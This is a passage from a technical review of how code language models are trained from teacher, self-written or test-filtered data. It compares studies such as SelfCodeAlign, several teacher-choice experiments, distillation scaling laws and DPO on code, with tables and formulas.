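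Limiting training can also filter out the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear teacher and student of the same kind, and prove that the student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples. It learns too little from fewer examples and picks up the teacher's noise from more. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can compensate when the teacher's training let it overfit noise. In another of their models, the student learns easy, task-specific features from the teacher and gets the hard ones from its own earlier training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a similar account and supports stopping training early so that the student keeps knowledge the teacher lacks.

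These results concern small mathematical models that output a number or a category. None covers a model that writes a long program, where one wrong token can ruin it all. The results therefore explain how a student code model could surpass a weak teacher, but we can't use them to predict when it will.

### Selection by tests

The remaining way to exceed a teacher is to use information that the teacher doesn't have to supply, such as test results. If a developer trains only on programs that pass tests, the optimum of demonstration training is the writer's distribution restricted to passing programs.

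How good the remaining data are follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share $p$ of the programs are right, the tests pass every right program, and they also pass a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of right programs among those kept is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose the tests pass 10% of wrong programs. If 40% of the programs are correct, the developer keeps 40 correct and 6 wrong programs out of every 100, so 87% of the kept data are correct. If only 10% are correct, the developer keeps 10 correct and 9 wrong programs, and the share falls to 53%.

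| Right programs before testing | Right after testing, if tests pass 10% of wrong programs | If tests pass 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |

These pass rates are illustrative assumptions, and real ones depend on the tests. In the table, the same tests are much less reliable on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong. Rejecting correct programs does less harm, since rejecting a fifth of them lowers the 87% only to 84%. The errors also carry over into preference pairs. At 87%, about one pair in eight has an incorrect program as its chosen answer.

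The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the programs, so a student gains from filtering its own attempts in the same way as from filtering a teacher's, provided it solves some of the problems. The gain can be large. For example, if the programs come from a model that is right 40% of the time on every problem, the optimal student is right 87% of the time.

The words "on every problem" are essential. Suppose a writer always solves four of ten problems and never solves the other six. Before testing, 40% of its programs are right, and afterwards 87% of the kept programs are right, as before. But the kept programs for the six hard problems are all wrong. The optimal student solves the same four problems as the writer, so its pass@1 is still 40%. Selection can raise pass@1 toward the writer's pass@k at a large k, but it can't add solutions that the writer never finds.

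Repeating the process may not help either, because wrong programs that passed once will pass the same tests again. The share of right programs stays at 87% until someone adds different tests. If the 10% of wrong programs that passed had done so by chance, a second round of writing and testing would raise the share to over 98%. If a model writes both the programs and the tests, as in Sivapiran and Uddin's study, the same misunderstanding of the task can appear in both, which makes $f$ larger.

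Reinforcement learning from test results has the same limits. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the closed-form solution multiplies the weight of every passing program by $\exp(1/\beta)$. As the penalty $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of failing programs goes to zero, and the optimum becomes the reference model's distribution restricted to passing programs. Demonstration training on the reference model's own programs, filtered to keep those that pass, has the same optimum.

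A developer could instead leave the model unchanged, train a separate reward model to recognize good answers, and use it to select an answer to each request. Seamus, Raman and colleagues, in *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, compare this with fine-tuning on good answers, using strings of ones and zeros as a stand-in for text. When the model being fine-tuned can represent the right solution, fine-tuning needs less data than the reward-model approach as answers get longer. This favours fine-tuning on selected programs, which run to hundreds of tokens, but only if the student has the capacity to learn them.

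## Experiments that change who writes the training data

Student models don't copy their teachers exactly, so the best programmer isn't necessarily the best teacher, and only experiments can show which teacher helps a student most. Few studies change only who writes the demonstrations, because changing the writer often also means new tasks, longer answers or a different filter.

### How SelfCodeAlign works

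In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SelfCodeAlign, a method for training code models without a teacher or human annotators. The base model writes all of its own training data.

The researchers started with 5 million documented Python functions from The Stack, a large collection of permissively licensed code. They removed near-duplicates, benchmark problems, and functions with type errors or poor documentation, which left 250,000 seed functions. The base model lists the programming concepts in each seed, such as pattern matching or data type conversion, and then writes a new task that uses them. A seed that compares two customer lists might yield "set intersection" and "sorting", which the model could turn into a task much like `common`. The prompts include worked examples because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions.

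The model then writes several answers to each task, each with its own tests. A sandbox runs the tests, and one randomly chosen passing answer per task enters the dataset. Listing the concepts first improved the trained student, which solved 65.2% of HumanEval+ with the full process and 59.8% when the model wrote tasks directly from the seed functions.

With CodeQwen1.5-7B as the base model, the process produced 74,000 examples, and training on them raised the model's HumanEval+ score from 45.7% to 67.1%. Scores on other benchmarks rose much less, from 60.2% to 65.2% on MBPP+, from 19.3% to 22.4% on LiveCodeBench problems published since September 2023, and from 38.4% to 39.0% on CanItEdit, a test of editing existing code. Part of the HumanEval+ gain therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the right form, as with CodeLlama.

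### Own data and other models' data

Wei and colleagues also ran the process with four other base models and trained the models on one another's data. Each column of the table gives one student model's HumanEval+ scores after training, with its score before training in brackets at the top. The models that wrote the data are listed from the weakest base model to the strongest.

| Author of the data | Student: StarCoder2-3B (27.4) | Llama-3-8B (29.3) | StarCoder2-15B (37.8) | DeepSeek-Coder-33B (44.5) | CodeQwen1.5-7B (45.7) |
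|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 35.4 | – | – | – | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1 | 42.7 | – | – | 54.9 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 39.0 | 40.2 | 55.5 | – | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 40.2 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 65.2 |

Each of the first four students did better after training on its own data than on data from the next-strongest model. The margins are two, four, four and six problems out of 164, so none is convincing alone, but all four are in the same direction. However, StarCoder2-3B solved 11 more problems after training on data from DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a much stronger model, than after training on its own.

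The last column shows that a strong model can learn from data generated by weaker ones. CodeQwen1.5-7B gained about three points from the data of StarCoder2-3B, which solves far fewer problems than CodeQwen1.5-7B did before training. It gained more from the data of each stronger model and most from its own data.

The table can't show why a model learns better from its own data. Each model that generated data wrote the tasks and tests as well as the solutions, and a weaker model may have written easier tasks or fewer solutions that passed the tests. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text close to what it would write itself. That is plausible, but tasks matched to the model's ability could produce the same pattern.

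They tested the filter separately, using CodeQwen1.5-7B both to generate the answers and as the model trained on them. With 15,600 answers in each training set, the model scored 57.9% after training on failing answers, 61.6% on randomly chosen answers, and 65.2% on passing answers. Increasing the random answers to 27,700 left the score at 61.6%, so more unfiltered data didn't make up for the missing filter.

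Surprisingly, training on failing answers still raised the student's score 12 points above its base model's. Some of these answers must be correct programs that failed a faulty test, since the model wrote the tests too. Even so, more than half of the total gain seems not to depend on correct code. The seven-point gap between failing and passing answers may also overstate the value of correctness, because the filter drops every task for which the model produced no passing answer, and the remaining tasks are probably easier or more clearly worded.

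### The comparison with GPT-4o

The best-known claim about SelfCodeAlign is that training a model on its own data worked better than training it on GPT-4o's. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 74,000 tasks, collected one answer to each and trained CodeQwen1.5-7B on those answers. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers solved 65.9% of HumanEval+, and the one trained on its own data solved 67.1%, a difference of two problems.

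The comparison also changes two things at once, because only the self-written answers had to pass tests. A fair test needs all four combinations of author and filter:

| Author of the answers | Unfiltered | Filtered by tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 61.6 (smaller run) | 67.1 (65.2 in the smaller run) |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | No result |

In the smaller run, filtering raised the score by 3.6 points. If it had the same effect in the full run, CodeQwen's unfiltered answers would have scored about 63.5%, somewhat below GPT-4o's. Filtering might also have raised GPT-4o's score, though perhaps by less, since fewer of its answers would have been wrong. The tasks were not neutral either, because CodeQwen had written all of them and passed its own tests on each.

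The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that self-written code is better training material than GPT-4o's. It does suggest that, on tasks like these, a seven-billion-parameter model that makes several attempts and runs tests can replace single, unchecked answers from GPT-4o. This matters to anyone who can't or won't use a closed model.

The benefit of filtering seems to vary. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) generated 63,200 answers per dataset with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 and tried several ways of discarding the worse half. None clearly beat keeping all the answers. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) did find a benefit on newly written competition problems. It ran several candidate solutions to each problem, treated the most common output for each test input as correct, and kept the solution that did best. Training on 64,000 solutions chosen this way gave 53.4% on LiveCodeBench,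 compared with 47.0% for unchecked solutions.

The share of wrong answers may partly explain this. Only 24% of CodeQwen's random answers passed its own tests, so a filter had many answers to remove. DeepSeek-R1 would have made fewer mistakes on Guha and colleagues' questions, and an imperfect filter could discard enough good answers to cancel the benefit of removing bad ones.

### When a stronger teacher gives a weaker student

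SelfCodeAlign's cross-table suggests that a large lead in ability makes a model a better teacher. Studies with more teachers have found many exceptions.

In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. In several model families, a mid-sized teacher produced better students than the largest one. For example, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was a better teacher than the version with 405 billion. In a further comparison of teachers for one student, the student's average score was 16.2 with Qwen2.5-72B and 5.7 with GPT-4.

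These scores come from general chat benchmarks judged by GPT models, and the study didn't test code. GPT-4's answers were shorter than the others, and the researchers suspect that the judges marked its student down for brevity. Since the length of an answer doesn't affect whether it passes a test suite, the GPT-4 result may not hold for code.

Xu and colleagues explain the exceptions by compatibility, which they measure by how improbable the teacher's answers are under the student model. A score combining compatibility with a reward model's rating of the answers predicted the ranking of teachers with an average correlation of 0.89. The best reward model alone reached 0.87, so compatibility added little in this study.

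Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that the best teacher depends on the student's size. They trained ten students, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on teachers' solutions to 7,500 maths problems. They compared a 72-billion-parameter teacher with a 3-billion-parameter one, and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a non-reasoning model of the same size. A reasoning model writes out long working, including checks and revisions, before its answer. Each figure below is an average over five maths benchmarks.

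| Student | Small teacher | Large teacher | Short working | Long working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter student did better when trained on a mixture of examples with long and short reasoning than on either kind alone. It scored 45.9 when a fifth of the examples had long reasoning and the rest had short.

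Li and colleagues attribute the small students' trouble to limited capacity, but short training may have contributed, since their students went through the data only twice. Wu and colleagues compared long and short reasoning on code, using a 7-billion-parameter student and 200,000 tasks. After three passes through the data, training on long reasoning gave a LiveCodeBench score of 42.9%, compared with 35.0% for short reasoning. After eight passes, the scores were 60.3% and 43.1%. Students need more training to benefit fully from long reasoning, so two passes may understate its value. Wu and colleagues also used different models to write the two sets of solutions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long ones, and a Qwen model without long reasoning wrote the short ones.

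Guha and colleagues compared three reasoning models as teachers for code. Each teacher answered the same kinds of coding questions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples from each. The student averaged 29.5 on three code benchmarks with QwQ-32B as teacher, 27.2 with DeepSeek-R1, and 0.5 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B produced the better student even though DeepSeek-R1 is stronger at coding and scores nine points higher on one of those benchmarks. The 0.5 average suggests that the student had stopped producing usable programs.

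### Eleven teachers and five students

The fullest comparison with newer models is in maths. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. They repeated every pairing three times with fresh solutions and averaged the results. The table gives average scores on four maths benchmarks for three of the five trained models.

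| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3 | 31.2 | 50.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 29.6 | 47.3 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 40.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 33.3 | 51.8 | 76.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 52.0 | 77.4 |
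| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 83.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 74.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 49B | 82.3 | 33.0 | 48.3 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 54.1 |
| Magistral-Small | 24B | 71.0 | 30.6 | 47.6 | 68.8 |

A teacher's score is a poor guide to its students' scores. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from these figures, is about zero for the 3B and 7B students and 0.49 for the 14B student. The 14B student also belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not explain the higher correlation. No student matched its teacher in any of the 55 pairings, even when the teacher was much smaller.

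Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for all five students, and OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models were the next worst for four of them. Magistral-Small scores slightly lower than Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus on the benchmarks, yet the 7B student scored 12 points higher with Magistral-Small as its teacher. Llama-3.1-8B, the only student that isn't a Qwen model, did best with a Qwen teacher, as the Qwen students did, so the Qwen teachers' good results may not be due only to similarity between teacher and student.

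Yang and colleagues argue that the best solutions are unfamiliar to the student but not too strange. They look at two numbers for each token. One is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives it. The other is its rank among all the tokens that the student could write next. For a whole solution, the rank-surprisal ratio is

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)},$$

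and lower is better. A token that the student expects with probability 0.9 has rank 1 and surprisal 0.11, for a ratio of 9.5, and it has almost nothing to teach. A token with probability 0.001 in 40th place has a ratio of 5.8. One with probability 0.1 in second place has a ratio of only 0.87, because the student wouldn't usually write it but already considers it a reasonable choice.

The ratio's correlation with performance after training averaged 0.86 across the five students. Surprisal alone is a poor guide, because it favours teachers such as Magistral-Small, whose solutions the student already assigns high probability but learns less from. Computing the ratio requires only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities, so a developer could use it to choose among closed teacher models. Its success on maths makes it worth trying on code, where programs with the same behaviour can differ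 widely in style.

A teacher's familiarity with the domain may matter too. *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models as teachers, UniXcoder, which is specialized in code, and ModernBERT, a general model. ModernBERT did slightly better on the three tasks itself, but students of all five sizes did better on average with UniXcoder as teacher, though the difference was negligible for the smallest. The students were small classifiers that learned from the teacher's probabilities to detect defects, recognize duplicate code and predict exceptions, so the study did not test code generation.

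### Open and closed teachers for code

A 2026 comparison on code by Wu and colleagues seems to favour closed teachers. Their student, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, solved 17.5% of LiveCodeBench before training. It solved 27.7% after training on 32,000 tasks from a pipeline built on one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and 35.9% after training on the same number from what they call the proprietary pipeline.

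That label is misleading, because the solutions in the second pipeline came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, both open models. OpenAI's closed models extracted concepts from existing code, wrote the tasks and removed any task that GPT-5 could never solve. The eight-point difference could come from better tasks, stronger models writing the solutions or the extra filter. It shows that the quality of the whole pipeline matters, but it isn't evidence that a student model needs solutions written by a closed model.

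### Teachers trained to explain known solutions

If solving problems and teaching are different skills, a developer could train a model specifically to teach. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. They gave the model each problem with its correct solution and asked it only to explain how to get from one to the other.

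The reward measures how much the explanation helps a student model. Let $q$ be the problem, $s$ the solution and $e$ the explanation. In simplified form, the reward is

$$\log \pi_S(s\mid e,q)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(e\mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_S(e\mid q)\big).$$

The first term is high when the student, given the explanation, assigns a high probability to the correct solution. On its own, it would reward a teacher that copied the solution into the explanation. The second term prevents this by penalizing steps that are likely under the teacher only because it was given the solution. The full version averages both terms over tokens and adds a term for the worst token, so that one baffling step lowers the reward noticeably even in a long explanation.

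Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, this reward gives the teacher useful feedback even on problems it could never solve itself. Cetin and colleagues trained the teacher on about 17,000 maths and coding problems, then trained students on its explanations. The comparison group learned from solutions to the same problems that far larger models had written and other developers had filtered and edited.

| Student | Examples | Before training | Larger models' solutions | 7B teacher's explanations |
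|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The scores are averages over two maths benchmarks and one of graduate-level science questions, none of which tests code. The advantage on the full data is small. On AIME 2024, one of the benchmarks, the trained teacher's students solved only one more of the 30 problems than the comparison students at each size. With 1,000 examples, the lead is larger.

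A 7-billion-parameter teacher improved a student more than four times its size, which is striking, but the teacher didn't have to know the answers. For code, someone must first supply correct programs, so this method only reduces the need for a strong model to write the explanations.

### The capacity gap and the distillation scaling law

Researchers had described a "capacity gap" in distillation well before reasoning models existed: beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it under controlled conditions. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on English web text. Each student learned only from its teacher's token probabilities, and the researchers then measured its loss on real text, where lower is better. They fitted the results with this formula:

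$$L_S = L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{\widetilde{L}_S\,d_1}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of the student and teacher, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the loss the student would have reached by training directly on the same amount of text. The other symbols are positive constants found by fitting. The formula matches the measurements to within about 1%.

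Everything after the first $L_T$ measures how badly the student imitates its teacher. This part shrinks with a larger student or more training, but grows as the teacher improves and becomes harder to imitate. A better teacher therefore produces a worse student when this part grows by more than $L_T$ falls. For example, if $L_T$ falls from 2.6 to 2.4 while the imitation part rises from 0.1 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.70 to 2.75.

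Where this happens depends on the student's training as well as its size. More training makes the student better at imitation, so it can benefit from a stronger teacher. This could explain why Wu and colleagues' student needed more passes through the data to get the most from long solutions.

In some runs, the student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher. The formula can't reproduce this, because its imitation term is always above zero when the constants are positive. It is therefore a good guide for choosing a teacher, but it can't predict when a student will end up with a lower loss than its teacher.

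Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats training directly on text when a suitable teacher already exists and student training is limited. With enough data or computing power, direct training catches up. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, direct training is the better use of the same resources.

It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to code models that learn from written solutions. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), an earlier study of pretrained models, proposed that the best teacher is 2.5 times the student's size. For a 7-billion-parameter student, that would be a teacher with about 17 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the two best teachers for a student of that size had 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and one with 4 billion was almost as good.

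Busbridge and colleagues found that only the teacher's loss matters, not its size. But their teachers shared one design and one source of text, so they differed in little except strength. Released models also differ in how they write. Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B are about equally good at Yang and colleagues' maths problems, yet the 7B student scored nine points higher when it learned from Qwen-3-8B than when it learned from GPT-OSS-20B.

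## Experiments that compare demonstrations, preference pairs and rewards

A developer who knows which programs in a collection pass their tests can use the passing ones as demonstrations, or pair them with the failing ones for preference training. Reinforcement learning instead rewards new attempts by the student. These methods have different optima in theory, but we can't tell from the theory how much the choice matters for a real student. The most useful experiments keep the programs the same and change only the method.

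### Demonstrations first, then preferences

Sivapiran and Uddin published the broadest comparison of this kind on code in July 2026. They trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of each. Each model generated its own data with a modified SelfCodeAlign pipeline, which yielded between 33,000 and 70,000 pairs, each with one passing and one failing answer.

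After demonstration training on the chosen answers, each model continued with DPO or BoNBoN on the full pairs. This second stage added no new correct programs, so any change must come from the rejected programs or the extra training. Longer demonstration training probably wouldn't have had the same effect, because in pilot runs the models stopped improving on held-out data by the end of the first stage.

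The table gives the percentage of HumanEval's 164 problems that each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Before | After demonstrations | Then DPO | Or BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 37.2 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 61.0 | 57.9 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 72.0 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 85.4 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
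| CodeLlama-7B, base | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.0 | 40.9 | 37.2 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 33.5 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 66.5 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, base | 46.3 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, instruction-tuned | 72.0 | 73.8 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

The Llama-3-8B base model improved most, from 37.2% to 53.0% with DPO. It still finished below the 61.0% that Meta's instruction-tuned version scored before this training. The instruction-tuned version got worse at each stage and ended at 56.1%.

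For most of the other models, the preference stage did little. Across the five base models, DPO added 15 solved problems to the total after demonstrations, ten of them from Llama-3-8B. Across the five instruction-tuned models, it reduced the total by four. BoNBoN added 14 problems on the base models and lost 19 on the instruction-tuned ones. Llama-3-8B's gain from DPO also doesn't hold on every benchmark. On MBPP+, the base model's score rose from 52.6% to 55.8% after demonstrations, then fell to 54.5% after DPO.

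Sivapiran and Uddin describe a 40% drop in the CodeLlama-7B base model's score as a catastrophic failure, but the model went from solving five problems before training to solving three after it. They also conclude that base models remain worse than instruction-tuned ones after alignment. This holds for all five base models on HumanEval, but on MBPP+ the best aligned versions of the Llama-3-8B and CodeLlama-7B base models scored 57.4% and 48.1%, higher than any version of their instruction-tuned counterparts.

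The reported success rates are inconsistent. In one passage, alignment improves correctness in 67.1% of cases for base models and 51.4% for instruction-tuned models. In another, the rate is 20% for both kinds combined, and in a third it is 15.8% for instruction-tuned models. Different thresholds for success might explain this, but it is safer to rely on the individual scores.

Sivapiran and Uddin's suggestion to stop if the demonstration stage makes a model worse is better supported, at least on HumanEval. That stage lowered the scores of four of the ten models, and DPO brought only one of them back to its starting score.

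Every student learned from its own answers, so the study can't show whether a teacher's answers would have worked better. It also included no runs with a reward model or with rewards from tests, so it can't show how reward-free methods compare with reward-based ones.

### What failing answers add to correctness

A smaller study found a clearer benefit from preferences. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected tasks and tests from the internet, including from LeetCode and Codeforces. Three instruction-tuned students each generated eight answers to every task, and the researchers picked one passing and one failing answer at random, for a total of about 3,000 pairs. They trained one copy of each student on the passing answers alone and another on the pairs with DPO.

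| Student | HumanEval+ before | Passing answers only | DPO | MBPP+ before | Passing answers only | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 77.4 | 73.8 | 82.9 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.7 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 32.3 | 30.5 | 34.8 | 45.8 | 45.5 | 46.6 |

DPO beat training on the passing answers for every student, on these benchmarks and on the original HumanEval and MBPP. The largest difference was 9.1 percentage points, for CodeQwen1.5-7B on HumanEval+. Miao and colleagues write that training on the passing answers alone also improved the students, but in their results it did so in only one of twelve comparisons. An instruction-tuned model has already seen many correct solutions, so it probably learns little from a few thousand more that it wrote itself, whereas its own mistakes, labelled as mistakes, give it new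 information.

Both studies started from the same CodeLlama-7B-Instruct model, which solved 39.0% of HumanEval. After DPO, it scored 42.7% in Miao and colleagues' study and 37.2% in Sivapiran and Uddin's. The second study used more than twenty times as many pairs, so a shortage of pairs is unlikely to explain its lower score. Miao and colleagues used tasks and tests from outside the model, while Sivapiran and Uddin's student wrote its own, so more of its pairs may have the wrong answer marked as chosen. Sivapiran and Uddin also trained the student on demonstrations before DPO. Neither study varies these factors separately.

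The results also depend on which model generated the pairs. Miao and colleagues swapped the data from CodeQwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and repeated the DPO stage. CodeQwen's HumanEval+ score still rose, but it reached only 79.9% with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, compared with 82.9% with its own. DeepSeek-Coder scored 69.5% with CodeQwen's pairs, slightly below its score before training, although CodeQwen was the stronger model. One reason may be that another model's failing answers can contain mistakes that the student would never have made.

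In *Code-Optimise*, Gee, Gritta and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with four base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 384 training problems from MBPP. The researchers kept problems with at least two passing answers and one failing answer, which left 183 to 261 problems per model. They paired passing answers with failing ones and, after timing the passing answers, also paired quick passing answers with slow passing ones.

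Each cell in the table gives pass@1 and pass@100 on HumanEval, which none of the training problems came from.

| Student | Before | Demonstrations (all passing answers) | DPO, pass/fail pairs | DPO, quick/slow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 12.0 / 39.0 | 13.9 / 40.2 | 14.3 / 45.7 | 14.2 / 42.1 |
| StarCoder-3B | 17.2 / 61.0 | 19.4 / 56.1 | 21.5 / 70.1 | 21.0 / 67.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.1 / 79.3 | 26.4 / 82.3 | 30.1 / 86.6 | 28.2 / 84.8 |
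| CodeLlama-13B | 27.8 / 87.2 | 27.9 / 82.9 | 33.2 / 88.4 | 32.6 / 88.4 |

Demonstrations raised pass@1 by an average of 1.4 points and pass/fail pairs by just over 4. Quick/slow pairs raised it by 3.5 points even though they contain no incorrect programs, so most of DPO's benefit here can't come from contrasting correct code with incorrect code. One possible explanation is that slow answers tend to be longer and messier, so the student learns to write a short function and stop.

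Pass@100 also rose in all four models after DPO, by up to nine points, while training on demonstrations lowered it in two. This suggests that DPO did more than make the students reliable on problems they already solved occasionally. The evidence is limited because Gee and colleagues sampled every model only at temperature 0.6. Codex did best on pass@100 at a higher temperature, so the original models might also have solved more problems with more varied attempts.

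### Speed and length

Training on the quick/slow pairs had a small and uneven effect on program speed. Afterward, CodeLlama-13B's programs ran 7% faster than before on MBPP and 3% slower on HumanEval. CodeLlama-7B's ran 3% slower on MBPP and 13% faster on HumanEval, where plain demonstration training made them 23% faster. Gee and colleagues ran each program 50 times and repeated this in five separate processes. But the typical program finished in under a millisecond, which leaves little time to save, so harder problems with slower solutions would be a better test.

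Some of the individual improvements are real. In one task, which was to check whether a list contains duplicates, the original model wrote code that compared every element with every other. The student trained on quick/slow pairs wrote code that compared the length of the list with that of the corresponding set, which takes far fewer steps on a long list.

Preferences changed the length of the answers much more. On MBPP, CodeLlama-13B's median answer was 223 characters before training, 523 after training on demonstrations and 116 after training on quick/slow pairs. Demonstration training teaches the model to copy everything in a passing answer, including comments, example calls and sometimes the text of another exercise. DPO can make such additions less likely, provided they appear more often in the rejected answers. Shorter answers take less compute to generate, which probably matters more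 for small exercises than a few microseconds of running time.

### Style and readability

Tests can't show whether a program is readable, so preference training for style needs another way of choosing between answers. Sivapiran and Uddin built a second set of pairs with prompts that asked for qualities such as readability or efficiency. However, the only selection rule they describe is the one they used for the first set, where the chosen answer passes the tests and the rejected one fails. If they also used it for the second set, their readability pairs contrast working code with broken code.

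Their headline result is a 75% gain in quality for the CodeLlama-7B base model on CODAL, the benchmark on which a language model rates answers. The average rating rose from 0.48 to 0.84 out of ten. The lowest rating is supposed to be 1, so an average below 1 suggests that most answers got a zero or no usable rating. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct also averaged only 0.60 in this study, but 6.00 when Weyssow and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark with the same judge, GPT-3.5. Some difference in prompts or scoring must explain this, and until someone finds it, the percentage gains for models with very low scores mean little.

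The result for instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B is more convincing. Its average score fell from 5.42 to 5.15 after training on demonstrations, then rose to 6.53 after DPO, with gains in all five qualities. A developer who stopped after the poor demonstration stage, as advised, would have missed this improvement, the largest in the study. DPO left each of the other four instruction-tuned models within 0.2 points of its starting score.

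The CodeUltraFeedback experiment used a teacher's judgments instead of tests. Weyssow and colleagues first trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct on about 100,000 answers written by GPT-4. For DPO, they used 9,500 tasks with answers from a pool of 14 models. For each task, they used the answer GPT-3.5 had rated highest as the chosen one and the answer it had rated lowest as the rejected one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then each judged the students against the same reference answers.

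| Training of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.46 | 4.72 | 37.9 |
| Demonstrations | 5.83 | 5.84 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 | 42.3 |
| Demonstrations, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 | 43.1 |

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, DPO after training on demonstrations raised the student's score by 1.25 points, close to GPT-3.5's own score of 7.18, but with GPT-4 as the judge the gain was 0.01. GPT-3.5 had also labelled the training pairs, so the student may have learned GPT-3.5's particular preferences.

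However, when two of the researchers rated 100 answers from the final student, which was trained on GPT-3.5's preferences, their ratings agreed more closely with GPT-3.5's than with GPT-4's on four of the five qualities. For readability, agreement corrected for chance was 0.83 and 0.91 with GPT-3.5, and 0.48 and 0.43 with GPT-4. This shows that GPT-3.5 scored these answers much as people did. But the researchers didn't rate answers from the student trained on demonstrations alone, so the ratings don't show that people would prefer the final student's answers.

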